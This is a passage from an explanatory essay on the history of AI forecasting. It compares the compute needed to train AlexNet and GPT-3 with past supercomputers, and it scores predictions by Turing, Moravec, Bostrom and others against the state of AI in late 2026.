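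In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network with 650,000 neurons in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million pictures. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards that were made for computer games and cost about $500 each.

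Training this network, now known as AlexNet, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table shows how long other machines would have needed, if each instruction counts as one operation and the supercomputers run at their HPL speeds.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI machine, up to 1990 | 10⁶ | 16,000 years |
| Typical AI machine, 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 32 years |
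| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 5 days |
| BlueGene/L, June 2005 | 1.37 × 10¹⁴ | 1 hour |

A computer that could have trained AlexNet therefore existed fifteen years before anyone trained the network, but no ordinary AI researcher could have used one. This fits Moravec's explanation well. It also counts against a simple version of his argument, because the network needed about a hundredth of the computing power he estimated for the brain in 1998, and it only labelled pictures.

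Even access to ASCI Red might not have been enough. Nobody had collected a million labelled photographs in 1997, and the Toronto group used newer techniques that made large networks learn faster and memorise less. Researchers also have to run a network many times to find a version that works, which they could do on their own $500 card but hardly with a few days' allocation on a weapons laboratory's computer. The price kept falling. In 2012 Google trained a large network on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of the same size on three computers with graphics processors.

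Even the best machines of 2005 would have been too slow for later systems. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take BlueGene/L 70 years and Summit about a month. Capacity was therefore a constraint, at least for language models trained in this way. Better methods might have needed much less computation, but nobody has shown how. AI Impacts similarly notes that a machine with worse software than the brain's may need better hardware to match it, and vice versa.

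Moravec had foreseen part of this. In 1998, he expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot, then copy the trained programs into many robots. He did not adjust his forecast dates for the extra computing.

AI developers no longer have to wait for other people's machines. Only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest since the project began in 1993. Tom's Hardware attributes this to chips going to AI data centres instead. ITPro quotes an estimate that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

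### What AI can do in late 2026

In 1998, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem-proving were foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century.

Progress has been uneven. AI systems now hold long conversations on almost any subject, write working software and solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists. They also state falsehoods with confidence and can go wrong in long jobs that a competent person would finish. Robots have improved much less, and none can do the range of manual work that an ordinary adult can. Moravec rated social interaction and hand-eye coordination as about equally hard for computers, but conversation has turned out to be much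 easier.

People in the field disagree about whether any system is human-level. Those who think one is point to tests on which the best systems match or beat professionals. Sceptics answer that tests have clear questions and quick marking, whereas most jobs involve vague goals, physical tasks or months of learning on the job. Much of this dispute is about definitions, so it makes more sense to score each forecast by what its author predicted.

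| Forecast | What was to happen | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers do well at the imitation game by about 2000 | Missed; reached by 2025 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is chess champion by 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon, 1960 (often dated 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines by 1978 | Missed |
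| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978 | "Truly smart machines" by 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, April 1998 | AI around 2020 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike machines between about 2038 and 2048 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by 2033 | Open |
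| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open, except in the short version |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Transformative AI, median about 2050, later 2040 | Open |

Turing's forecast is the easiest to settle, because he gave a time limit and a percentage. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute conversations in which a judge typed to a person and a program at once. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent, so he was right about the task but about 25 years too early. Kurzweil's forecast is still open because his bet on it requires two-hour interviews.

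Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. No system meets that standard. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence, and that he gave it less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, so his forecast will not have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by then.

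Moravec's later predictions also can't be judged yet, but his timetable has already slipped. He expected general-purpose robots with 5,000 MIPS of computing power and the abilities of a lizard in about 2010. Home computers had twice that power by 2009, but most of the robots people were buying were vacuum cleaners rather than general-purpose machines.

### Studies of past forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

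Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing on this question. They had expected this, because people learn to judge well from quick feedback, which AI forecasters almost never get. The experts' disagreement is good evidence that most of them were wrong. Their forecasts' resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence, since a correct forecast made twenty years in advance would look the same.

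Only 12 of the 55 predictions in their data fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not support the popular idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they die. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reexamined the same collection and found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how far away they predicted AI to be. It also found that people who make public predictions expect AI sooner than similar people who answer surveys, so a collection of published predictions probably skews toward earlier dates.

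Armstrong and Sotala also criticize forecasts they describe as "Moore's law hence AI", including Bostrom's 1998 paper. They say managers can often predict progress that comes from steady work, but nobody can predict progress that needs a new insight. Extrapolating from hardware treats AI as steady work. They accept this only if the forecaster shows that no new insights are needed, and they found that many don't try. Bostrom did try, arguing that neuroscience would provide the learning rules, but the forecast he based on this argument failed.

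None of these studies scored hardware-based forecasts as a group, and there are few to score. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, Luke Muehlhauser reported that the collection had only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power towards an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser warned that the sample might be heavily biased because the people who assembled it came from the same circles as many of the forecasters.

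He also described a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which gives some idea of what people expected without a hardware curve to extrapolate from. About 27 percent thought machines would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. So more than half expected it by 2022. Moravec's 1998 dates of 2038 to 2048 were later than that majority expected, even though he is usually counted among the optimists.

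Some evidence supports using a model of any kind. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five predictions in detail, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment. A model at least has parts that someone can check and correct, as Crox did with Cotra's rate for algorithms.

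In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts beyond AI and found it difficult to learn much from old ones, partly because their wording was often too vague to judge. Several forecasts in the table above are also hard to judge. "Truly smart machines" could mean almost anything, and Good gave no probability for his guess of 1978.

In the best-known errors before 1980, forecasters expected AI too soon. In more recent errors, they have often underestimated the speed of progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 was faster than most experts expected.
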